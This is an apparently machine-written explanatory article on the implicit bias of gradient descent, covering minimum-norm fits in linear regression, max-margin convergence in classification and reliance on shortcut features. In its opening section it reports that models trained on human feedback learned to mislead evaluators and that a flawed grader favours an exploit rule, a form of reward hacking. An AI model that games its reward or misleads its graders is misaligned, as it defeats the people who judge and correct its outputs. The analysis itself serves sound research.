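# Implicit bias of gradient methods: which zero-loss solution training selects, and whether it is the intended one

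## Why does a perfect fit to the training data leave open what was learned?

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one solution rather than another when the training objective scores both equally. This matters because a modern neural network can usually fit its training data perfectly in a great many ways, and those fits can disagree about almost everything outside the data.

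A model, in this setting, is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixel values of a photo and puts out a score for each possible label. Its designers collect training examples, each an input together with the label they want for it, and choose a loss function, which condenses the mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels into a single number. Gradient descent lowers that number step by step. From a starting point θ₀, usually random, it computes the gradient of the loss L (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

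θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does the same with an estimate of the gradient from a few examples at a time. A fit is perfect when the loss reaches zero. With the loss functions usual in classification the loss only approaches zero as the weights grow, and that counts as a perfect fit too. A feature is any property of the input that can influence the output, whether a raw pixel or something the network computes from many pixels, such as the presence of horns or of grass.

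### Counting the exact fits

Suppose a model distinguishes cows from camels using two features. The label and the first feature, x₁, are both +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The second feature, x₂, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, then fitting any photo exactly requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. This equation has a line of solutions. The weights (1, 0) use only the animal, (0, 1) use only the ground, and (3, −2) use both. All three fit the training data exactly, but for a cow on sand they give 1, −1 and 5. More photos of the same kind would not narrow the choice, because each would give the same equation.

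The general case works the same way. Suppose there are n examples and d weights, with d greater than n, a setting that Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, and most of the literature call overparameterized. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y the vector of labels. A linear model with weight vector w fits the data perfectly if Xw = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, solutions exist for any labels and form a flat space of d − n dimensions, because there are d − n independent directions v for which Xv = 0, and adding such a v to a solution changes no output on the training data. It does change the output on a new input x whenever v·x is not zero. Such a v exists for any x that is not a weighted sum of the training inputs, and scaling it can give the output at x any value while the training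 loss stays at zero.

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so its perfect fits form a curved set, and d − n is only a rough guide to its size. But networks can have many more weights than they need to fit the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2n weights, plus one for each input dimension, can reproduce any labels on n examples. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights. One of the networks they trained on such images had 1,649,402 weights.

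The older way to choose among fits is to change the objective. In explicit regularization, the designers add a penalty, commonly a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector, and minimize the sum of loss and penalty. In the cow example, (1, 0) has squared length 1 and (3, −2) has 13, so the two no longer tie. The solution that minimizes the sum usually fits the training data slightly less than perfectly. Implicit bias adds no penalty and so gives up no fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) likewise distinguishes giving up fit for the sake of simplicity from breaking ties among models that all fit perfectly.

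According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, which perfect fit training selects depends on the algorithm, its starting point, the way the parameters encode the function, and the path that training takes. Zhao also warns that a preference for certain fits does not guarantee good performance on new data. "Preference" is a figure of speech, because gradient descent does not compare alternatives but follows the slope from wherever it starts, which leads to some perfect fits and not to others. In simple linear models, theorists can characterize these fits exactly, by the shortest weight vector or the widest margin between the classes.

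### The random-label puzzle

Interest in the subject grew out of a failed expectation that a model with far more weights than it needs would overfit, that is, fit the accidents of its training data and do badly on anything new. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer on images of handwritten digits and of objects, increasing the number of hidden units and using no explicit regularization. On the digits, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Larger networks were expected to do worse on test images, but their test error kept falling. Even with random labels on 5 percent of the examples, the larger networks showed no significant overfitting. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro conjectured that optimization was leading towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps of low norm. They also asserted, without measuring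 it, that the vast majority of a large network's perfect fits would overfit badly.

Zhang and colleagues gave every training photo in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a random label. The labels had nothing to do with the photos, but a network with 1.6 million weights still fitted all 50,000 of them. It scored 9.78 percent on the test photos, about what guessing yields. The same network also fitted all the true labels with every explicit regularizer off, and then scored 85.75 percent on the test photos. Adding weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and random cropping of the images raised that score only to 89.05 percent. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photos in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels.

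These results are hard to explain with the classical guarantees, under which training error is a reliable guide to error on new data if the model can express only a narrow range of functions. Networks that can fit 50,000 random labels have too wide a range to support that inference, yet they did well on new data when trained on true labels. The training objective doesn't explain the difference between good and bad perfect fits either, because it gives them the same score.

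Researchers disagree about how deep the puzzle goes. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the random-label results with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, and got similar behaviour from a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. Wilson argues that this behaviour requires only a flexible model with a soft preference for simple functions, and that bounds which weight each function by a prior preference have covered the case for decades. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only when the data happen to suit the preference, so calling the preference "simplicity" does not explain why it succeeds. They have a point, and it also bears on whether a model learns the intended rule. If a preference among perfect fits is good only relative to a task, the same preference may lead to the right rule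 on one dataset and a wrong one on another.

### When a wrong rule fits as well

In the debate over random labels, success means accuracy on test examples from the same source as the training examples, but many wrong rules are also accurate on those examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, at the top left or bottom right. Sorting the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by position therefore gives the right answer for every training picture and every test picture of the same kind. People usually have shape in mind, but to find out which rule a network uses, one has to move or resize the shapes.

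In case A, every label is correct, but a shortcut feature also fits the labels. A shortcut feature is a property that correlates with the label in training but isn't what the task is about. A common example is a photo background that matches the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence, but didn't include "cow" in its top five tags for cows by the sea.

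The background can match the animal in every training photo. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar-looking animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and gives each animal a single background throughout training, for instance snow for one and grass for the other. More often there are exceptions. In the artificial data of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the shortcut feature agrees with the label on most examples and points the wrong way on a small fraction λ, while all the labels are correct. A network that relies on such a shortcut can reach zero loss only by memorizing the exceptions. It has to fit each one through details peculiar to that example, such as a certain shadow or fence post, which don't help it classify anything else. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025)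 describes this kind of fit, with a shortcut for the majority of the examples and overfitting for the rest.

In case B, some of the labels are wrong, or some of the rewards are, if training scores the model's own outputs. For example, a grader can be fooled by confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgments of text from language models with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. In the programming task of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators were wrong 31.3 percent of the time before the model was trained on human feedback and 45.7 percent of the time afterward. Reward models, which stand in for human graders during training, have similar faults. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists among their biases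 a preference for assertive language regardless of correctness, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that biases persist even in state-of-the-art reward models.

If a model is trained to predict the fooled grader's marks, the intended rule, "approve the answer if it is correct", no longer reaches zero loss by itself. It disagrees with the grader about every confident mistake, so a network that follows it must memorize those marks one by one. The rule "approve the answer if it is correct or sounds sure" predicts all the marks, including the grader's errors, so the network has nothing to memorize. Wrong labels allow such a rule only if they follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, and their networks still fitted them all perfectly, but they had to memorize the random errors because no rule predicts them.

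Case B is also harder to detect. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) proposes measuring how far a network follows the feedback rather than the truth by subtracting its validation accuracy from its training accuracy. This works if the validation labels are true. If the same grader marked both sets, a network that had picked up the grader's habits would show no gap.

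A model that fits the training data perfectly may thus have learned the intended rule and memorized any exceptions to it. It may instead have learned an exploit rule, which relies on a flaw in the data, the labels or the reward, and memorized the exceptions to that rule. Or it may have memorized every example and learned no rule. Two hypothetical datasets help compare these possibilities. The first has 1,000 photos, 20 of which show the animal on the unusual background. The second has 1,000 answers marked by a grader that approves every confident answer, including 50 that are wrong.

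| Kind of perfect fit | Case A: photos to memorize | Case B: answers to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule plus exceptions | 0 | 50 |
| Exploit rule plus exceptions | 20 | 0 |
| Pure memorization | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Real networks may well fall between the rows, as the weights (3, −2) did in the cow example by using both animal and ground. Still, the table shows why the two cases need separate treatment. If training favoured the fit with the least to memorize, it would favour the intended rule in case A and the exploit rule in case B, and the two rules would tie in case A if there were no exceptions. The AI safety argument that training will find the loopholes in a flawed reward depends on whether training does favour such fits, which must be settled by proof and experiment. Which perfect fit does gradient-based training reach when several are available, and what determines the choice?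 When the data, the labels or the reward are flawed, is that fit the intended solution or one that exploits the flaw?

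## Which exact fit does gradient descent reach in linear regression?

When a linear model has many exact fits, gradient descent on the squared error reaches the one closest to its starting point. This is because gradient descent can change the weights only by linear combinations of the training inputs.

### The proof

Let xᵢ now stand for the whole i-th training input, a vector of d numbers, and yᵢ for its label. X and y are as before, with n smaller than d and no input a weighted sum of the others. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared errors,

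L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length, or norm, of a vector. The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. After any number of steps, the weights equal the initial weights w₀ plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) base their proof on this fact in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*.

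The remaining d − n independent directions v satisfy Xv = 0, so moving w along them changes no training output. Each v is perpendicular to every training input, so no gradient step has a component along it, and v·w keeps its starting value throughout training.

Meanwhile the errors shrink. Write rₜ = Xwₜ − y for the vector of errors after t steps. Multiplying the update rule by X gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηXXᵀ) rₜ,

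where I is the identity matrix. Because no input is a weighted sum of the others, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are all positive. If the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest of them, every step shrinks the error along each eigenvector by a fixed factor. The errors go to zero, and the weights settle at a point w∞ that fits every example exactly.

It remains to show that no other exact fit is as close to w₀. Any other exact fit has the form w∞ + v, with Xv = 0. The displacement w∞ − w₀ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it is perpendicular to v, and by Pythagoras's theorem

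‖w∞ + v − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖v‖².

The right-hand side is larger than ‖w∞ − w₀‖² unless v is zero, which completes the proof.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, write the endpoint as a formula:

w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

Here X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which takes a list of desired outputs and returns the shortest weight vector that produces them. X has no ordinary inverse because many weight vectors produce the same outputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. Gradient descent therefore ends at the starting weights plus the smallest change that corrects all their errors. If w₀ = 0, the result is X⁺y, the shortest weight vector that fits the data, called the minimum-norm solution.

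In the cow and camel example, an exact fit requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the minimum-norm solution is (0.5, 0.5). This solution weights the animal and the ground equally, so it outputs 0 for a cow on sand.

### How far the result reaches

The endpoint does not depend on the step size, as long as training converges to an exact fit. SGD reaches the same point, since a gradient estimated from a few examples is also a combination of training inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues extend the result to any loss that is smallest at a single finite output for each example. They also extend it to training from zero with momentum, a common variant in which each step repeats part of the previous one. Scaling the whole gradient does not change the endpoint either, but optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately can reach a different one, as Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) show in *Dual Space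 Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*.

Zhao proves that the solutions found with an explicit penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights approach X⁺y as λ approaches zero. This limit is exactly the solution that gradient descent from zero reaches without a penalty.

A small weight norm does not guarantee good predictions. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On the raw images, the fit had a test error of 1.2 percent and a norm of about 220. After a wavelet transform of the images, the test error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose to 390. The theorem identifies one fit for a given set of features, but it does not establish whether those features lead to good predictions.

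"Closest" also depends on how one measures distance. Mirror descent is a generalization of gradient descent that replaces the squared Euclidean distance with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function ψ and its tangent:

D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′)·(w − w′).

Mirror descent with ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² is gradient descent. For other choices of ψ, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent, if it reaches zero loss, reaches the exact fit with the smallest divergence from the starting point. The choice of ψ can change the fit substantially. With the single input (1, 2) and the target 1, gradient descent from zero reaches (0.2, 0.4). Mirror descent with an entropy function for ψ, started from tiny positive weights, comes close to (0, 0.5), which puts no weight on the smaller feature.

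### A shortcut three times the size of the intended feature

A single training example can show what the theorem implies for shortcuts. Suppose the intended feature is 1, the shortcut feature is 3, and the target is 1. The exact fits are then the weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, and (0, ⅓) use only the shortcut.

Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 3), so if the weights start at zero, the shortcut's weight is always three times the intended feature's. With a step size of 0.05, the weights are (0.05, 0.15) after one step and (0.075, 0.225) after two, and they converge to (0.1, 0.3). The intended feature then contributes 0.1 to the prediction and the shortcut contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. On a new input where the shortcut is flipped to −3 and the intended feature is still 1, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

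The lengths of the weight vectors also show this result. The intended-only fit (1, 0) has length 1, the shortcut-only fit has length 0.333, and (0.1, 0.3) has length 0.316. A large feature needs only a small weight to produce a given output, so fits that use it have short weight vectors.

Size counts twice in this calculation, because a larger feature gets a larger weight and each unit of that weight has a larger effect. If the shortcut has size s and the intended feature has size 1, the shortcut supplies

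s² / (1 + s²)

of the prediction. This is half for s = 1, 0.8 for s = 2, 0.9 for s = 3 and 0.99 for s = 10. Flipping the shortcut gives the wrong sign whenever s is greater than 1. Even a change of units matters: recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the feature by 100, and its contribution relative to the other feature by 10,000, though the information is the same.

The calculation does not depend on which feature the designers intended the model to use. If they had intended the larger one, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that was 90 percent right. So in a linear model started from zero, whether the implicit bias helps or harms depends on which feature is larger.

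The minimum-norm solution can even use a redundant feature of modest size, because splitting a prediction across two weights can make the weight vector shorter. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example with two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the target 2z₁ + 2z₂. A spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Without s, the minimum-norm fit puts a weight of 2 on z₁. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, which halves the squared length of the weight vector from 4 to 2.

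Whether this does harm depends on α. Since s contains αz₂, the second model in effect gives z₂ the weight α. The correct weight is 2, and the model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0, so removing the spurious feature makes the predictions worse for any α between 0 and 4. Relying on a feature that the designers did not intend can therefore improve accuracy, although it leaves the model vulnerable if that feature's relationship to the others later changes.

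The implicit bias has this influence only when more than one exact fit exists. In the two-feature example, adding a second training example with the shortcut flipped, (1, −3), and the same target of 1 would leave (1, 0) as the only exact fit. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a statistical version of this. They measure how much the output follows the spurious part of an input, such as the background, after replacing the core part at random. In linear regression with no penalty and enough data to determine the weights uniquely, this reliance averages to zero over the label noise.

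Adding a penalty on the weights brings back reliance on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on this reliance grows with the feature's variance in the direction where it varies most, which corresponds to s² in the two-feature example. They also study a model that passes the inputs through a large number of fixed random features and then fits a linear model to the results. With far more weights than examples, this model behaves like linear regression with a penalty even when its own objective has none, so it can pick up the spurious correlation that the smaller model avoids.

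### Starting somewhere other than zero

Suppose next that training begins at (0.5, 0), with some weight already on the intended feature. The starting output is 0.5, so an error of 0.5 remains. The smallest correction divides this error by the squared length of the input, 1² + 3² = 10, and moves that far along the input:

(0.5, 0) + (0.5/10) × (1, 3) = (0.55, 0.15).

The shortcut now supplies 0.45 of the prediction instead of 0.9. Flipping it gives 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1, which is weak but has the right sign. The data, loss and algorithm are unchanged.

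| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on the training example | Output with the shortcut flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.15) | 1 | +0.1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| (0, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.32) | 1 | −0.92 |

To find how much intended weight is enough, start from (a, 0). Training has to make up an error of 1 − a, of which the intended feature supplies a tenth and the shortcut nine tenths. With the shortcut flipped, the output is

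a + 0.1(1 − a) − 0.9(1 − a) = 1.8a − 0.8,

which is positive when a is greater than 4/9, or about 0.44. For a shortcut of size s greater than 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of (s² − 1)/(2s²). This approaches one half as s grows but never reaches it. If the starting weights already produce half of the target from the intended feature, and put nothing on the shortcut, then no shortcut is large enough to reverse the sign. The reason is that training changes the weights only as far as the remaining error requires, and a better start leaves less error for the shortcut to absorb.

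The protection also applies to harmful starting weights. In the last row of the table, starting with a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut makes the final model worse than starting at zero. Training from (0, ⅓) would not change the weights, since the loss is already zero. A random start also permanently affects the solution. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) points out that gradient descent cannot converge to the minimum-norm solution if it starts outside the span of the data (the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs).

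When a model trains on one dataset after another, each run starts from the weights where the previous one ended. Evron and colleagues study this with a linear model that learns a series of tasks, each to zero loss and without access to the earlier ones. In the two-feature example, suppose the model first learns a case without the shortcut, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Starting from zero, it reaches weights (1, 0), which already fit the example (1, 3), so the second run changes nothing and the model ignores the shortcut. In the opposite order, the weights first reach (0.1, 0.3) and then (1, 0.3). The shortcut keeps its weight of 0.3 because the second example doesn't contain the shortcut and so produces no gradient on that weight. The model now outputs 1.9 on the first example, whose target was 1. Training on both examples together would have given weights (1, 0).

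A pretrained model likewise starts later training with features it has already learned. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves for a simple two-layer model that fine-tuning favours exact fits that reuse these features.

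## Which classifier does gradient descent reach when the classes can be separated?

When a linear model can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the model's weights towards the classifier with the widest margin, wherever training starts. The weights keep growing instead of settling at a point as they do in regression, and their direction converges very slowly.

### A loss with no minimum

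The labels yᵢ are now +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. Multiplying each input by its label gives zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. The score of an example, mᵢ = w·zᵢ, is positive when the model classifies it correctly. The logistic loss is

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)).

The data are linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive score. An overparameterized linear model has such a vector if no input is a weighted sum of the others. The minimum-norm fit X⁺y is one such vector, because it outputs yᵢ on each example, so every score is yᵢ² = 1.

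On separable data this loss has no minimum. Its gradient is

∇L(w) = −Σᵢ zᵢ / (1 + e^(mᵢ)).

If a vector u separates the data, then u·zᵢ is positive for every example, so u·∇L(w) is a sum of negative terms. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w, and the loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without bound.

But they grow more and more slowly. Take a single example whose input has length 1, and replace the logistic loss with e^(−m), where m is the score. The two losses are nearly the same for large scores. With very small steps, the score grows at the rate e^(−m). If it starts at zero, it is log(1 + t) at time t, and the loss is 1/(1 + t). Each further unit of score takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

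Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any predicted class, so the predictions depend only on the direction w/‖w‖.

### The max-margin theorem

The margin of an example is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, mᵢ/‖w‖, which is its distance from the decision boundary. The max-margin classifier makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. To find it, one can fix the scale of the scores and solve

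minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

At the solution, the smallest score is 1 and the smallest margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest weight vector has the widest margin. The hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method, solves this problem directly to find the solution, ŵ. Its support vectors are the examples closest to the boundary, those with ŵ·zᵢ = 1.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the same direction, although neither the norm nor the margin appears in its objective. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

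w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Dividing by the length gives w(t)/‖w(t)‖ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖. They also proved a version for more than two classes, trained with the cross-entropy loss usual in deep learning.

Suppose the three examples are z₁ = (2, 0), z₂ = (1, 2) and z₃ = (3, 3). The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.25), which gives them scores of 1, 1 and 2.25. The first two are the support vectors, and deleting the third would leave ŵ unchanged. In regression the third example would matter, because the squared loss penalizes any score other than 1, including 2.25. If every example is a support vector, ŵ is the minimum-norm fit X⁺y, so gradient descent from zero reaches the same direction in both tasks.

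Designers often add a constant feature of 1 to every input so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. Gradient descent then minimizes the norm of all the weights, including the one on the constant. A standard support vector machine leaves that weight out of the norm, so the two methods can reach different boundaries.

### Why the closest examples take over

The idea of the proof is to assume that the direction converges to some w∞ and then work out what w∞ must be. The argument is simplest with the loss e^(−m).

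1. Because the loss goes to zero, every score goes to infinity. The weights are roughly g(t)w∞, with g(t) growing without bound.

2. Each example adds e^(−mᵢ)zᵢ to the update, so its influence shrinks exponentially in its score, roughly as e^(−g(t) w∞·zᵢ).

3. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate. In the example above, if w = ŵ log t, the two support vectors have influence 1/t and the third has 1/t^2.25. After 1,000 steps the third has about 1/5,600 of the influence of either support vector, and after a million steps about 1/32,000,000.

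4. From then on, the updates are almost entirely sums of support vectors with positive coefficients. The weights grow without limit, so whatever they contained earlier becomes a negligible share of them. The limit must itself be such a sum. In the example, ŵ = (3/16)z₁ + (1/8)z₂.

5. A vector that satisfies all the constraints, and is a nonnegative combination of the examples that satisfy them with equality, meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. This problem is convex, so only the optimum meets them.

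The logarithm follows from the same calculation. If the weights are ŵ log t, a support vector's influence is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and log t increases by about 1/t per step, so the two sides of the update match. The full proof must also show that the direction converges and that the leftover terms stay small. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) divides training into three phases, the first driven by all the examples and the other two dominated by the support vectors.

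### How slowly the direction settles

Since ρ(t) stays bounded while ŵ log t grows, the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, as does the gap between the current smallest margin and the widest possible one. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues give a simple dataset on which training converges no faster than these rates.

Suppose the direction error is 0.1 after 1,000 steps. To reduce it to 0.01, log t must grow tenfold, so t must reach 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 30 trillion years. Over the same period, the loss would fall by a factor of 10²⁷.

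The delay occurs because the step size is fixed, so the updates shrink as the gradient vanishes along with the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, keep the steps large by dividing each gradient by the current loss, and prove that the margin gap then shrinks like log t/√t. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites still faster rates for normalized gradient descent and accelerated methods. The table below ignores the constants in these rates.

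| Method | Margin gap shrinks like | Total steps for a gap ten times smaller than at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 1/log t | 10³⁰ |
| Gradient divided by the loss, decaying steps | log t/√t | 340,000 |
| Normalized gradient descent | 1/t | 10,000 |
| Accelerated methods | log t/t² | 3,400 |

Even with a fixed step size, gradient descent roughly aligns with the max-margin direction much earlier than it closely aligns with it. In simulations in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026), the weight vector did most of its turning early, while its norm was still growing. Bao proves a weaker alignment than the simulations show. With inputs of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of 0.1, the best cosine the bound can guarantee between the weight vector and the max-margin direction is about 0.31, an angle of about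 72 degrees.

### How many steps good predictions need

Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, argues that good predictions require only a reasonably large margin on most of the examples, which training reaches far sooner than the max-margin direction. If good predictions required that direction itself, the theorem would be nearly irrelevant to practice, because training converges to it so slowly.

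Let γ be the maximum margin, with inputs again of length at most 1. If all one knows is that the direction error shrinks like 1/log T, then ensuring a positive margin on every example takes at least about e^(1/γ) steps. For γ = 0.01, that is roughly 10⁴³. Shamir instead bounds the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong after any number of steps T, having trained on n examples, by about

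1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term begins to shrink usefully once T exceeds 1/γ², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.01. After about n steps the second term dominates, and further training neither improves the bound nor worsens it.

The proof compares the examples' scores with the length of the weight vector. Shamir shows that when the loss has fallen to ε, this length is at most 2 log(1/ε)/γ, where γ is the maximum margin. A low average loss means that few examples can have low scores. Most examples therefore have a large margin, meaning a high score relative to the length of the weight vector. For instance, if γ = 0.1, then after a million units of training time at least 99 percent of the examples have a margin above 0.025, a quarter of the maximum.

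The remaining examples can take much longer. Shamir constructs a dataset in which, after each input is multiplied by its label, a majority group sits at (1, 0) and a small minority at (−½, 3γ). Training first follows the majority, which pushes the minority to the wrong side of the boundary. The minority begins to turn the weights only when the majority's scores are high and its gradients are small. In the worst case, classifying all n examples correctly takes on the order of n/γ² steps. This delay will matter for shortcuts, where the exceptions to the shortcut are such a minority.

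Shamir's bound assumes that one classifier separates all possible data with margin γ, so it does not cover random errors in the labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study such errors in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. With enough weights, the training set is still separable, but no classifier is right about all new data. They prove that the model's loss on new data grows without bound if training continues forever, whereas stopping early gives predicted probabilities that approach the true ones as the training set grows. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach near-optimal accuracy, while any classifier that fits the training set perfectly needs exponentially many. However, the best stopping time in their proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

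The loss on new data can rise even as predictions become more accurate. As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, and the logistic loss on each of them grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They recommend using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training. The theorem does not cover this network. Training it past 400 passes also gained little, because validation error had already fallen to 9.1 percent, with training error at 0.07 percent.

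### What the result depends on

The theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail, meaning that its slope shrinks like e^(−m) for large scores m. The logistic and exponential losses both have such a tail. Nacson and colleagues extend the result to a wide family of losses whose slopes shrink faster than any power of m, provided that the directions of the weights and gradients converge. Within the family they analyse, an exponential tail gives the fastest convergence for a fixed step size, so choosing another tail does not fix the slow convergence.

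If the loss has a polynomial tail, distant examples keep their influence. When the loss is 1/m for large m, its slope has magnitude 1/m². An example whose score is 2.25 times that of the closest one therefore has about a fifth as much influence, however large the weights become. Step 3 of the argument therefore fails, and distant examples can pull the boundary away from the max-margin position.

With some losses, gradient descent can reach a margin far below the maximum. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) construct datasets of n examples on which the maximum margin stays constant as n grows, but the loss m^(−b) leads to a margin on the order of n^(−1/(b+1)). For the loss 1/m this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the margin. They also construct a loss that keeps alternating between exponential and polynomial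 stretches, for which the direction never converges.

Their main theorem relates all these cases to explicit regularization. For any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, gradient descent with small enough steps has the same limiting direction as the lowest-loss weights with norm at most B, as B grows, if either limit exists. So in classification, as in regression, training without a penalty gives the same result as training with a norm penalty that shrinks to zero. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), because that loss reaches zero at finite weights. Training with it typically stops at a point that depends on the initial weights.

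Soudry and colleagues also assume a step size small enough for the loss to decrease steadily. Wu and colleagues later state the max-margin limit for any fixed step size when the inputs are linearly independent. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that large steps can make the loss fall faster, although they make training unstable.

Whether the classes can be separated matters more. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that large steps can leave the weights cycling instead of converging if the classes overlap. Ji and colleagues show that with small steps, the weights converge to a finite point in the directions that the inseparable examples span. The weights grow without bound only in perpendicular directions, and only if some of the data can be separated there.

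### What the starting point still decides

As in regression, training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input. But when the classes can be separated, the rest of the weight vector grows without limit, so the unchanged part's share of the whole shrinks toward zero. This is why the limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights.

The starting weights can still affect predictions for as long as anyone would train. Take the earlier example with an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of 3, and label it +1. Gradient descent eventually converges to the direction (1, 3) from any start, and this direction gives the wrong class when the shortcut's sign is flipped. Starting from weights (a, 0), training adds some multiple c of (1, 3), so the score is a + 10c on the training example and a − 8c with the shortcut flipped. The flipped example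 is misclassified once c passes a/8, when the training score is 2.25a. With the logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, reaching this point takes 8 steps for a = 1 and about 5.9 billion steps for a = 10. The larger start takes longer because its initial loss is 0.00005, so its gradients are tiny from the beginning.

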